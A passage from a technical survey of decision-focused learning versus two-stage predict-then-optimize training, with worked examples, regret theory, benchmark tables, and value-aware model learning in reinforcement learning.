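| 200 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Each method is best at one of the three sample sizes, even though the model's standard deviation is wrong in the same way at all three. With 20 days of data, random error in the estimates matters more than the wrong standard deviation. By 5,000 days, the random error has almost gone, and the wrong standard deviation determines which method is best.

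The 2023 paper by Elmachtoub and colleagues proves that when the model is misspecified, the limiting regret of decision-focused learning is never higher than that of two-stage training. In their experiments with stock and investment portfolios, two-stage training did best with a correct model and worst with a misspecified one, even with only 10 to 50 records in some tests. They also warn against always choosing the richest model family, because a correct family may need so many parameters that a simpler, misspecified one makes better decisions when data are limited.

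### Lasting regret and rare large losses

The theorem from 2023 leaves a gap, because the ordering of the methods reverses as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. The 2025 paper by Elmachtoub and colleagues examines what happens in between by breaking regret into terms that shrink at different rates:

two-stage regret ≈ A₁ + B/√n + C₁/n

decision-focused regret ≈ A₂ + C₂/n

A₁ and A₂ are the limiting regrets, and A₂ is never larger than A₁. B, C₁ and C₂ are random because they depend on which data the decision-maker happens to have.

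Decision-focused learning has no 1/√n term because its target is the parameters with the lowest expected cost. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, so a small error in the parameters raises the cost only in proportion to the error's square. The target of two-stage training is the parameters that best fit the data. If the model is misspecified, the slope of the cost there is usually not zero, so a small error raises or lowers the cost in proportion to its size. In the shop, a slightly low estimate of θ improves the orders and a slightly high one makes them worse. These effects average out, so B makes two-stage regret more variable without changing its average.

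The 1/n terms can favour two-stage training. When the model is correct, A₁, A₂ and B are zero, and C₁ tends to be smaller than C₂ because maximum likelihood estimates the parameters more precisely. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that this advantage can remain when the model is slightly misspecified, and that two-stage training can then have a lower probability of very large regret.

Suppose the shop has 200 days of data and its model assumes a standard deviation of 1.02. The limiting regret is about 0.06 cents a day for two-stage training and 0.006 cents for decision-focused learning. But by the large-sample formulas, the probability that regret exceeds 3 cents is about 0.8% with two-stage training and 6% with decision-focused learning. A shop that mainly wants to avoid an unusually bad outcome would therefore choose two-stage training here.

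These results require smooth expected costs and a single best decision that changes gradually with the parameters. They therefore don't cover route choice or other linear problems in which the best decision jumps from one corner of the feasible region to another.

### Comparing the model's error with the noise

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, generalize the pattern in the shop example. The random error in an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They assume the misspecification shrinks too, and distinguish three regimes according to whether it shrinks faster than the random error, at the same rate or more slowly. Real misspecification doesn't shrink as a company collects data, but the assumption lets them study large samples without either kind of error becoming negligible by default.

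In the table, bias is the average decision error caused by a wrong model, and variance is the spread caused by random data. Each cell lists the methods from lowest to highest. SAA stands for sample average approximation and DFL for decision-focused learning.

| Misspecification compared with noise | Bias | Variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (smaller) | negligible for all | two-stage, DFL, SAA | two-stage, DFL, SAA |
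| Balanced (similar) | SAA, DFL, two-stage | two-stage, DFL, SAA | depends on the problem |
| Severe (larger) | SAA, DFL, two-stage | negligible for all | SAA, DFL, two-stage |

Decision-focused learning ranks in the middle in every column where the order is fixed. It can still have the lowest regret in the balanced regime, as it does in the shop with 200 days of data, because it removes most of the bias without adding as much variance as sample average approximation. In Lan and colleagues' stock-ordering experiment, it also had the lowest regret in the balanced regime under both kinds of misspecification they tested. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since another problem could have more bias to remove or more variance to add.

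The kind of misspecification matters as well as its size. Suppose a model assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only the average is unknown. If the true distribution is tilted slightly towards higher values, the effect is almost the same as raising the average. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates a higher average, and the decision has almost no bias even though the true distribution is not normal. Maximum likelihood can't correct a wrong standard deviation this way, because changing the estimated average doesn't make the model's distribution wider or narrower.

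A company rarely knows how misspecified its model is, so it can't look up the right method in the table. But the theory predicts how the choice should change as data accumulate. If the model family stays the same, the case for training on decisions gets stronger, though two-stage training may remain the better choice if the company uses the extra data to fit a more realistic model.

### Correct averages that lead to a wrong decision

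Two-stage training can also fail when every prediction is as accurate as possible. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies pipelines that predict several unknown quantities and then combine them in the objective. For example, a delivery company choosing a depot site may want to minimize travel time multiplied by demand, so that long journeys count more when there are more parcels.

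Suppose half of all days are dry and half are rainy. Customers order 10 parcels on a dry day and 30 on a rainy day, for an average of 20. The journey from a depot in the city centre takes 10 minutes on dry days and 30 on rainy days, which also averages 20. The journey from a depot beside the freeway always takes 22 minutes.

| Depot | Product of the averages | True average of the product |
|---|---|---|
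| City centre | 20 × 20 = 400 | (10 × 10 + 30 × 30)/2 = 500 |
| Freeway | 20 × 22 = 440 | 20 × 22 = 440 |

If the company predicts average demand and average travel time separately, the solver picks the city centre, which is worse by 60 parcel-minutes a day. Both averages are exactly right, but multiplying them ignores that journeys are slowest on the days with the most parcels. A model trained on decisions could raise its predicted travel time for the city centre to 25 minutes. That prediction would be wrong, but the solver would compare 500 parcel-minutes with 440 and choose correctly.

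Cameron and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two methods' costs can grow without limit as the number of uncertain quantities increases. In their construction, some pairs of quantities both have positive averages, but at least one is zero in every case, so their product is always zero. The two-stage pipeline multiplies the averages, which makes it predict a cost for options that are free and pick unnecessary alternatives that do have a cost. This is a worst case, and two-stage training gives the best decision if the objective is linear in the predictions or multiplies two quantities that are independent given the features.

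In a simulation with 20 customers and 20 possible sites, a hidden factor such as the weather affected demand and the travel times to half the sites. When demand and travel time were uncorrelated, two-stage training and decision-focused learning did equally well. As the correlation became more positive, two-stage training chose the wrong site more often. Decision-focused learning did as well as a benchmark that directly estimated the average product of demand and travel time.

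Negative correlation reversed the direction of the error in the two-stage estimates but barely changed the gap between the methods. The two-stage pipeline overestimated the cost of sites that were already the better choice, but it still usually picked one of them.

The benchmark is itself a form of two-stage training, because it estimates the average of demand times travel time and then gives the result to the solver. A company that knows about the correlation can use a similarly simple remedy. It can predict the product, or include the weather among the features so that the remaining variation is independent. The advantage of decision-focused learning is that nobody has to identify the relevant correlation in advance.

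Training on decisions doesn't always solve the problem either. Cameron and colleagues prove that in some cases, even the best decision-trained model can't lead the solver to the best decision. This can happen when the best decision is a compromise. For example, a solver that accepts only a forecast of rain or a forecast of dry weather will never choose a plan that is second-best in both kinds of weather, even if that plan has the lowest average cost.

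Published applications often multiply predictions in this way. Cameron and colleagues found examples in bus planning, ride-sharing, car supply chains and warehouse placement, none of which appeared to account for shared causes such as weather or season. They could not obtain the original data, so it is unclear whether the correlations were strong enough to change any decisions.

### Results on benchmarks

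Benchmark results mostly support the theory that decision-focused learning helps more when the model is less able to fit the data. Cameron and colleagues note that its advantage in Elmachtoub and Grigas's original experiments grew as the relation between features and costs became more nonlinear. In Lee and colleagues' route experiments, SPO+ barely helped on nearly linear data but helped a lot on the most nonlinear data.

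Liu and Grigas also found SPO+ effective compared with absolute and squared error on two other tasks, dividing money among investments and classification in which some mistakes are worse than others.

In their survey, Mandi and colleagues compare eleven decision-focused methods on seven problems with public data and find that no single method is best on all of them. This matters because the theory in this section usually describes a method that minimizes regret exactly. A researcher who switches from squared error to a particular surrogate also introduces that surrogate's errors, so a poor result may be due more to the surrogate than to training on decisions.

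Two-stage training also does better in some tests. On Lee and colleagues' new routes, the model trained on squared error had about a third as much regret as SPO+. In Yang and colleagues' portfolio test, a neural network trained only for accuracy beat the trees fine-tuned on decisions, though that comparison is less clear because the two models also differ in type.

Most of the synthetic tests fit a linear model to data that the researchers made nonlinear. This lets them control how misspecified the model is, but it can't show how misspecified models tend to be in practice. A company that would otherwise use a well-tuned flexible model should expect a smaller gain from decision-focused training than these tests suggest.

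### Scheduling calls to mothers

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN provides one of the few tests of decision-focused learning outside a simulation. It sends automated voice messages with health information to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening over time, and health workers can phone only a few each week to encourage them to continue. The aim is to maximize the number of messages heard.

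The scheduling system treats the problem as a restless bandit, a model in which each person moves between states (here, listening and not listening) whether or not anyone intervenes. A predictive model estimates how likely each woman is to move between these states with and without a call. A solver uses those probabilities to rank the women by how much a call would help.

*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) tested the two training methods on past data from the programme, with enough staff to call 18 of 638 women each week. Two-stage training predicted the women's behaviour more accurately, but decision-focused learning chose better calls on both of the study's measures. The decision-focused schedule led women to listen to an estimated 50 more messages in total. Its advantage was larger when there were fewer past records. In the shop example, scarce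 data favoured two-stage training instead, but the theory for that example doesn't cover decisions that affect people's later states.

A test on past data can't settle the question because it can only estimate what would have happened under a different schedule. According to *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024), researchers tested AI scheduling in simulation, then in a field study, and then deployed it at scale. They added decision-focused learning after several rounds of refinement. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a report on five years of the project, finds that the scheduling system kept more women engaged and improved health behaviour. It credits these long-term results to restless-bandit scheduling as a whole, so the results don't show how much the training method contributed.

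Verma and colleagues (2023) tested the training methods separately in a six-week field study of 9,000 women. The group whose calls were scheduled by the decision-focused model had a statistically significant reduction in lost engagement, while the two-stage group did not. This is the most direct real-world evidence for decision-focused learning in the programme. But one method can reach statistical significance and another miss it even if their true effects are similar, so the result is stronger evidence that the decision-focused schedule worked than that it was better than the two-stage one.

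## Errors in the measure of decision quality

The comparisons so far assume that the costs used to score decisions in training are accurate, but real records can be biased, noisy, incomplete or out of date.

### How a biased score shifts the decisions

Suppose route A always takes 30 minutes and route B takes 20 + 20x minutes, where x is a congestion index spread evenly between 0 and 1. The driver should take B when x is below 0.5. But B runs through a tunnel where the tracking device loses its signal, so the records leave out 4 minutes of every trip on B. In the records, B takes 16 + 20x minutes and appears faster than A whenever x is below 0.7.

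| Model takes B when | Share of trips on B | Recorded regret (minutes) | True regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is below 0.5 | 50% | 0.4 | 0 |
| x is below 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |

Training on decisions moves a model from the first row to the second, so true regret rises as recorded regret falls. In general, if the records show costs of c + b instead of c, the recorded cost of a decision w is c·w + b·w. Minimizing that sum favours decisions with a low b·w, whose costs the records understate. Small errors do little harm here, because the regret grows with the square of the missing time. If the records left out 2 minutes instead of 4, the true regret would be only 0.1.

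Two-stage training on the same records leads to the same mistake, because a model that fits them accurately predicts 16 + 20x for B. Testing on new trips doesn't reveal the problem if the same device records them. A human rating that consistently favours one kind of outcome would cause the same problem.

### Noise in the recorded costs

Errors in the records also distort regret, even when they average zero. They make some option look best in hindsight by luck, as in the optimizer's curse. If the ten equal options from the earlier example are routes timed in minutes, the one that looks fastest appears, on average, 1.54 minutes faster than it is. The recorded regret of always taking the same route therefore averages 1.54 minutes, although its true regret is zero.

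That excess is the same for every model, so it doesn't change which model has the lowest average regret. But it matters for surrogate losses that train the model towards the hindsight-best decision. Suppose A takes 31 minutes every day and B takes 30. The device records A's time as 2 minutes too short on six days out of ten and 3 minutes too long on the other four. These errors average zero, but A looks 1 minute faster than B on six days and 4 minutes slower on four. The figures are the same as in the earlier calibration example, where SPO+, Fenchel–Young and LAVA all chose A, but in that example A really was faster on most days, while here it is slower every day.

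Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2024) change the loss so that it estimates regret more robustly. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, keep an ordinary prediction loss and change how much each training record counts. They assume that fewer than half of the records are corrupted and that the company also has a small set of clean records, too few to train a model on.

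The method uses influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one training record counted slightly more. Suppose one clean record is the earlier case in which the solver wrongly picks A over B by a predicted margin of 2 minutes. Training records that widen this margin lose weight, and those that narrow it gain weight. The rule reverses for clean records on which the solver chooses correctly. The method averages these effects over the clean records, refits the model with the new weights and repeats the process, five times in the experiments.

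With a linear model and squared error, a training record's effect on a clean record is the model's error in predicting the training record's costs, measured in the direction that matters for the choice, multiplied by how closely the two records' features align.

The method reduced regret on random linear programs and shortest-path problems. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some sizes of the clean set, the method's regret bound is tighter than the bounds for training on all records equally or on the clean ones alone. The proof assumes that the corruption affects records at random and makes a neighbouring decision look better. The tunnel error doesn't fit these assumptions, because it affects every record of B's time.

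### Seeing only the chosen route

A score can also be biased when a model fills in missing outcomes. Travel-time data often give the total time of each trip but not the time on each road, so nobody knows how long another route would have taken. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train models for decision quality with such data.

Linear costs make the problem easier because routes share roads. Suppose a trip has two legs, with two possible roads for each. One route takes 30 minutes on average, changing only the first road makes it 33, and changing only the second makes it 34. Changing both must then make it 37, even if no driver has tried that route.

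For each past trip, let z be the route driven, C its total time and f(x) a model's prediction of the time on every road. Hu and colleagues replace the unknown cost vector with

f(x) + Σ(x)⁺z·(C − z·f(x))

Σ(x) is the average of the matrix zzᵀ over past routes with features x, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the matrix has no ordinary inverse. The second term uses the error on the observed trip to correct the model. Dropping this term gives the direct method, which relies entirely on the model, while setting f to zero makes the formula rely entirely on the observed trips. If each decision is a single option, the version with f set to zero is the inverse probability weighting from the refugee example. That example used it only to evaluate a finished rule, but here the estimates also determine which rule the training finds.

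The method requires past routes varied enough to estimate the travel time on every route the solver might choose, and past choices that did not depend on unrecorded information about travel times. If a dispatcher avoided the tunnel whenever the radio reported an accident, the records would include tunnel trips only from days without a reported accident. A model trained on those records would send too many drivers through the tunnel.

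Hu and colleagues split the data in half and score each half with a model fitted on the other, so that noise in a trip's record doesn't affect the model that scores it. Training can then use an adapted version of a surrogate such as SPO+. Their regret bound has terms for the complexity of the set of decision rules, for how far the best rule in that set falls short of the best possible one, and for errors in the estimated costs. They suggest estimating the costs with a flexible model, even if the model that guides the solver is simpler. In their simulated shortest-path problems, using the linear structure worked significantly better than treating each route as a separate option.

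### Decisions that turn out to be impossible

If the model predicts a constraint, a wrong prediction can have lower ordinary regret than the correct one. In the earlier knapsack, item A has weight 6 and value 9, and items B and C each have weight 5 and value 6. With the true capacity of 10, the best choice is B and C, worth 12. If the model predicts a capacity of 11, the solver packs A and B, worth 15, for a regret of 12 − 15 = −3. If it predicts 16, the solver packs all three items and the regret falls to −9. Neither load fits, but training on this score would teach the model to overestimate the capacity.

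*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) replaces regret with two opposing losses. The infeasibility penalty applies when the solver's decision breaks a real constraint, and pushes the model to predict constraints that would rule that decision out. The optimality-preserving loss applies when the predicted constraints exclude the truly best decision or come close to excluding it. In the example, a predicted capacity of 11 triggers the infeasibility penalty, which lowers the prediction, and a predicted capacity of 9 triggers the optimality-preserving loss, which raises it.

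Neither loss works alone. A predicted capacity of zero avoids the infeasibility penalty because an empty knapsack always fits, and a huge predicted capacity never excludes the best choice. The method, called Odece, therefore minimizes

α × infeasibility penalty + (1 − α) × optimality-preserving loss

so a larger α makes the decisions more cautious. Mandi and colleagues tested it on knapsacks with unknown weights, knapsacks with unknown capacities, and a factory buying ores of unknown metal content to make brass. Each cell shows the percentage of infeasible decisions, followed by the percentage regret of the feasible ones.

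| Training method | Unknown weights | Unknown capacities | Brass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 33.5 / 6.3 | 58.8 / 17.1 | 53.2 / 16.9 |
| Odece, α = 0.2 | 95.2 / 1.7 | 79.1 / 12.3 | 79.0 / 8.1 |
| Odece, α = 0.5 | 13.4 / 8.1 | 5.3 / 39.2 | 47.1 / 27.0 |
| Odece, α = 0.8 | 6.5 / 12.7 | 3.8 / 42.8 | 17.4 / 48.6 |

The weight α lets the decision-maker control the trade-off but doesn't remove it. None of the seven values tested beat squared error on both measures in any of the three problems. The regret figures are also hard to compare across methods, because they leave out infeasible decisions and so cover different cases for each method. CombOptNet, an earlier method for learning constraints, had an average regret of 0.0% on the knapsacks with unknown weights, but 99.6% of its decisions were infeasible.

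Another approach, from Hu, Lee and Lee (2023), lets the decision-maker repair an infeasible plan for a penalty, so every repairable plan can be scored. Mandi and colleagues object that the repair step is often specific to one problem. When they tried the approach on the brass problem with a high penalty for repairs, almost none of the decisions were infeasible in some training runs, and about 99% were in others.

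### Data that change after training

Accurate records can also go out of date. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) update the model after every decision, in a setting where the data and the objective may change. In each round, the model predicts the costs, the solver decides, and the true costs of all options are then revealed.

They propose two algorithms that smooth the solver's problem to obtain a gradient. The first refits the model to all past rounds, with random noise added to the total loss. The second adjusts the current weights using only the latest round. After T rounds, the first algorithm's average cost exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most about T^(−1/4), the same slow rate as in the earlier bound for SPO+. The second algorithm is compared with the best weights for each round, and its bound is about ((1 + P)/T)^(1/4),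 where P is the total distance that the best weights move. If they move by the same amount every round, P grows in proportion to T and the bound stops shrinking. Both results assume that near-ties between decisions are rare and that training comes close to the lowest loss, which is hard to guarantee for a non-convex problem.

In the main experiment, a linear model had to choose the cheapest of several items in each of 5,000 rounds. Both algorithms had lower average costs than online versions of SPO+ and squared-error training, despite larger prediction errors. The simulation redrew its hidden parameters around a fixed centre in every round, so it tests constant variation better than a lasting change.

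A company that can't keep retraining its model may instead prepare for change. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) trains a model to make good decisions under the worst distribution that is still close to the training data. The paper applies this to a language model service that predicts how many tokens (pieces of text) users will need processed, then reserves computing capacity. Too little capacity makes the service worse, and too much wastes energy.

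The result depends on which distributions count as close. One common definition, based on KL divergence, only lets the frequency of existing training cases change, so it can't cover new kinds of demand. Another, based on Wasserstein distance, allows new cases but is hard to optimize, and the usual approximations can make the model too cautious. Wen and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which generates realistic samples from noise. They train it to produce demand patterns that lead to poor decisions, and penalize it if it no longer fits the real data. They alternate this step with training the predictor on those patterns.

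They trained the predictors on 2023 conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud and tested them on seven datasets, which also included coding requests and data from 2024. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best achievable value, which includes the energy cost.

| Training method | 2023 conversations | Average of seven datasets | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-focused learning | 13.0 | 36.3 | 68.3 |
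| Added Gaussian noise | 9.5 | 29.2 | 56.4 |
| Randomly deleted values | 9.7 | 27.7 | 52.2 |
| Robust, Wasserstein distance | 6.8 | 33.5 | 68.9 |
| Robust, KL divergence | 8.0 | 26.1 | 50.7 |
| 3D-Learning | 5.2 | 16.4 | 31.4 |

3D-Learning cut the worst regret by more than half, while the Wasserstein method did slightly worse on that dataset than training with no protection. Some of the gain may have little to do with changing data, since 3D-Learning also had less than half the regret of ordinary training on new conversations from 2023. Training on decisions contributed only a small part of the gain. Wen and colleagues also tested a version that kept the generated data but trained the predictor on squared error. Decision-focused training did only 6.1% better than this version on average, and slightly worse on three of the seven datasets.

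### Protection against the worst-case cost

A model can also fail because the features it receives in use are less accurate than those in its training data. A natural precaution is to have the solver use the worst-case value of each prediction. Suppose route A is predicted to take 28 minutes but could take up to 6 minutes longer if the features are wrong, while route B is predicted to take 30 minutes and could take up to 1 minute longer. The worst cases are 34 and 31 minutes, so the solver picks B, even though A will usually be faster.

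Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, compare this approach, which they call SrPO+, with one that protects the whole decision, called SPrO+. SrPO+ raises each predicted cost to its own worst case before the solver runs. SPrO+ considers the largest increase in the total cost of a plan w when the vector of cost errors has a length of at most λ. The solver then minimizes

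ĉ·w + λ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the decision vector. Sending 10 units over one link gives a length of 10, while sending 5 over each of two links gives about 7.1. The extra term therefore encourages the solver to spread shipments out, and it makes the plan change more gradually with the predictions.

Caunhye and colleagues trained each method on clean data from a simulated network with 10 nodes and 30 links. They then made 100 corrupted datasets by multiplying each feature by a random factor between 0 and 6, within the overall limit the robust methods allowed for. They also doubled that limit in one variation and the size of the network in another. The table gives their reported regret.

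| Experiment | SPO+ | SrPO+ (worst-case costs) | SPrO+ (robust decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | mean 32.5, range 18–45 | mostly 38–85, peaks above 100 | mean 10.3, range 5–17 |
| Doubled limit | mean 32.4 | median 33.1, range 20–56 | below SPO+ in all 100 runs |
| Larger network | mean 28.6 | range 11–43, lower than SPO+ on average | mean 7.8, range 5.5–11 |

In the original experiment, protection against worst-case costs led to much higher regret than no protection. Caunhye and colleagues explain that SrPO+ treats every cost as equally important, whereas regret depends only on costs that affect the choice. But SrPO+ did better than SPO+ on the larger network.

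The advantage of SPrO+ may partly come from the simulation. According to the paper's description, the true costs in each case vary around a value based on the average features, not on that case's own features. If so, even clean features would not help predict which links have low costs that day, and a fixed plan that ignored them would do well. Such a test favors a method that makes decisions less sensitive to the features.

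### Rare large losses

Average regret can also be the wrong measure even when every record is correct, because it can hide rare but serious losses. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a level of 0.9 is the average over the worst 10% of cases. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CVaR with two pairs of routes. In each pair, nine days out of ten are normal and the tenth is unusual.

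| Choice | Normal day | Unusual day | Average regret | CVaR of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the alternative is B | 30 min | 30 min | 9 | 10 |
| B | 20 min | 60 min | 3 | 30 |
| A, if the alternative is B′ | 30 min | 30 min | 2.5 | 25 |
| B′ | 40 min | 5 min | 9 | 10 |

In the first pair, B has the lower average regret but loses 30 minutes on unusual days, so A has the lower CVaR of regret. In the second pair, B′ has the lower CVaR of regret, although it is 10 minutes slower than A on normal days and its longest trip is longer than A's. This is because a missed opportunity counts as regret, and taking A misses a 5-minute trip on unusual days. An ambulance service that wants to avoid long journeys should therefore minimize the CVaR of travel time, which is lower for A in both pairs.

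To reduce the CVaR of regret, the 2026 paper introduces RESTRO, which gives more weight to training cases with large losses. In each batch, it sets a threshold η at the 90th percentile of the losses and multiplies the gradient of a case with loss ℓ by

1 / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ/η − 1)))

With β = 10, a loss at half the threshold gets a weight of about 0.007, one at the threshold gets 0.5, and one 50% above it gets 0.993. The method works with existing surrogates and leaves the solver unchanged. With SPO+, the training objective plus an error term bounds the CVaR of true regret from above with high probability. The error term includes a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because only a tenth of the cases count towards the tail.

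Each training case shows only one outcome for its features, so RESTRO can't measure the worst 10% of outcomes for a given set of features. It uses the worst 10% of all cases instead. Mandi and colleagues prove that the CVaR over all cases is at least as high as the average of the CVaRs for each set of features, so lowering the CVaR over all cases lowers an upper bound on that average.

The tests of the method used standard benchmark data and versions with rare extreme costs. In the altered route problem, for example, some roads cost a tenth of the usual amount 80% of the time and three times the usual amount otherwise. The table gives the CVaR of regret.

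| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO with SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Routes, rare extremes | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, rare extremes | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

With rare extremes, ordinary SPO+ had about twice the tail regret of squared error on both problems. RESTRO removed that disadvantage, but on the route problem its lead over squared error was smaller than the variation between runs. Mandi and colleagues attribute the poor SPO+ results to the way it weights all cases equally. Squared error does the same, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the altered costs are skewed, which violates the symmetry condition under which SPO+ is calibrated.

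Weighting large losses more heavily is risky when the records contain errors, since a faulty record can produce a very large loss. RESTRO would give that record more influence, while Zhang and colleagues' method is designed to give it less. A company therefore needs to know whether its largest losses come from rare events or bad data before it chooses between the two methods.

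## Environment models trained for planning

A robot or a game-playing program makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. In model-based reinforcement learning, such an agent learns a model of its environment from experience and uses that model to plan. The agent tries to maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs.

Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A policy π chooses an action in each state. Its value v(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The learned transition probabilities p̂ correspond to the predicted costs in the delivery example, and the planner corresponds to the solver.

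A choice between just two actions at each step allows more than a million sequences over 20 steps, so a planner has many chances to find a plan that the model overrates. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, and the goal is on the other side, the best plan in the model goes through the wall.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a ledge. At each step it has a 1% chance of falling off, after which it earns nothing, but in the model that chance is zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the ledge is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in the model, but its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If a safe path earns 0.8 per step, its value is 80, so the planner wrongly chooses the ledge. An error of one percentage point thus causes a regret of about 30 and an optimistic bias of about 50.

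Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, give a general bound. If the rewards are known and the absolute errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most ε for any state and action, then

error in the optimal value ≤ γ·ε·r_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

where r_max is the largest reward per step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the model can make the same error at every step. On the ledge, ε is 0.02, since the model overestimates the chance of staying by 0.01 and underestimates the chance of falling by 0.01. The bound is 99, compared with an actual error of about 50.

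A second bound uses the error in a one-step value estimate, r + γ·v(s′), and divides it by 1 − γ only once. Nikishin and colleagues present this as an advantage of training models on values, but the second bound is no tighter for the model in the ledge example. The one-step error there is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 99 again. The second bound's advantage is that it excludes transition errors that don't affect value, and training can reduce the remaining error directly.

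### Accurate models that plan badly

Researchers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which rewards accurate prediction of the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image-predicting model with limited capacity. It may learn the background, which fills most of the pixels, and fail to learn a small moving object that matters for control.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem and measured it on two simulated tasks. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a running robot called half-cheetah. On data from expert trajectories, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, but on data covering the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear trend.

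A planner can perform badly even with an accurate model. In one experiment, researchers started with a cartpole model that let the planner earn a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The researchers searched for this failure deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

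As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Performance also declined when all the data lay too close to that trajectory, because the model couldn't handle small deviations from it.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of remedies, reports that a model's predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen using it.

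### Matching values instead of states

In 2017, Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which penalizes a wrong prediction by how much it changes the expected value of the next state:

loss = average over (s, a) of (E_p[v(s′)] − E_p̂[v(s′)])²

While the model is still learning, v is unknown, so the original method minimizes the loss for the worst v in a chosen class, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Farahmand's 2018 version, IterVAML, instead uses the agent's current estimate of v and alternates between improving the model and improving that estimate.

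Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely which errors such a model may make. For a policy π and any function v of the state, the Bellman operator T_π gives the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ·v(S′)]

Here A is the action that π chooses and S′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if their operators give the same result in every state for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

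Suppose a warehouse robot can take a job worth 25 or ride a lift that stops at floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Carrying parcels is worth 10 on either floor, while loading a truck is worth 30 on floor 2 and nothing on floor 1. The model is correct except that it predicts the lift always stops at floor 2. The table ignores discounting.

| Policies allowed | Lift's value in the model | Lift's true value | Choice | Regret |
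|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry parcels on both floors | 10 | 10 | job | 0 |
| Carry parcels or load the truck | 30 | 20 | lift | 5 |

With parcels only, both floors have the same value, so the false model is value equivalent to the true one for those policies and their value functions. Yet it assigns zero probability to any record that includes a stop at floor 1. Once the robot can load the truck, the correct value of the lift is 20, the average of 10 on floor 1 and 30 on floor 2. The false model predicts 30, so the planner makes the wrong choice. A model can be reliable for one planning problem and fail on another, as with a route model trained for one pair of start and end points.

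Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. With all policies and all functions included, only the true model remains. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Requiring a model to match the true one on three independent functions, for two policies that always choose different actions, leaves at most 140.

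The choice of the function class 𝒱 is therefore a compromise between saving model capacity and keeping the model useful for other tasks. A very broad class can turn the value-aware loss back into a measure of general accuracy. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the class contains every function whose slope is at most C, the worst-case loss equals C² times the squared Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted next states. That distance reflects the task only if the distance between individual states is measured in a way that reflects the task.

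In experiments with two small grid games and cartpole, Grimm and colleagues trained transition models of limited capacity on data from random actions, some for value equivalence and others for likelihood. Planning with the value-equivalence models generally led to higher reward, especially when capacity was most limited. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without reconstructing the board or the screen.

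### Differentiating through the planner

Nikishin and colleagues train the model on the outcome of planning. Let Q be the planner's estimate of the value of each action in each state. At the planner's solution, applying the model's Bellman update leaves Q unchanged. The implicit function theorem uses this condition to give the derivative of Q with respect to the model's parameters, and the chain rule then gives each parameter's effect on the reward the agent actually earns. They also smooth the choice of the best action, as decision-focused methods do for linear problems.

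The practical version is less exact because it trains Q for only a few steps before each model update and replaces a matrix inverse in the derivative with the identity matrix. Using the identity matrix worked as well as the inverse in tests. The practical version also minimizes the error of Q on real transitions instead of maximizing reward directly, because maximizing reward required more data.

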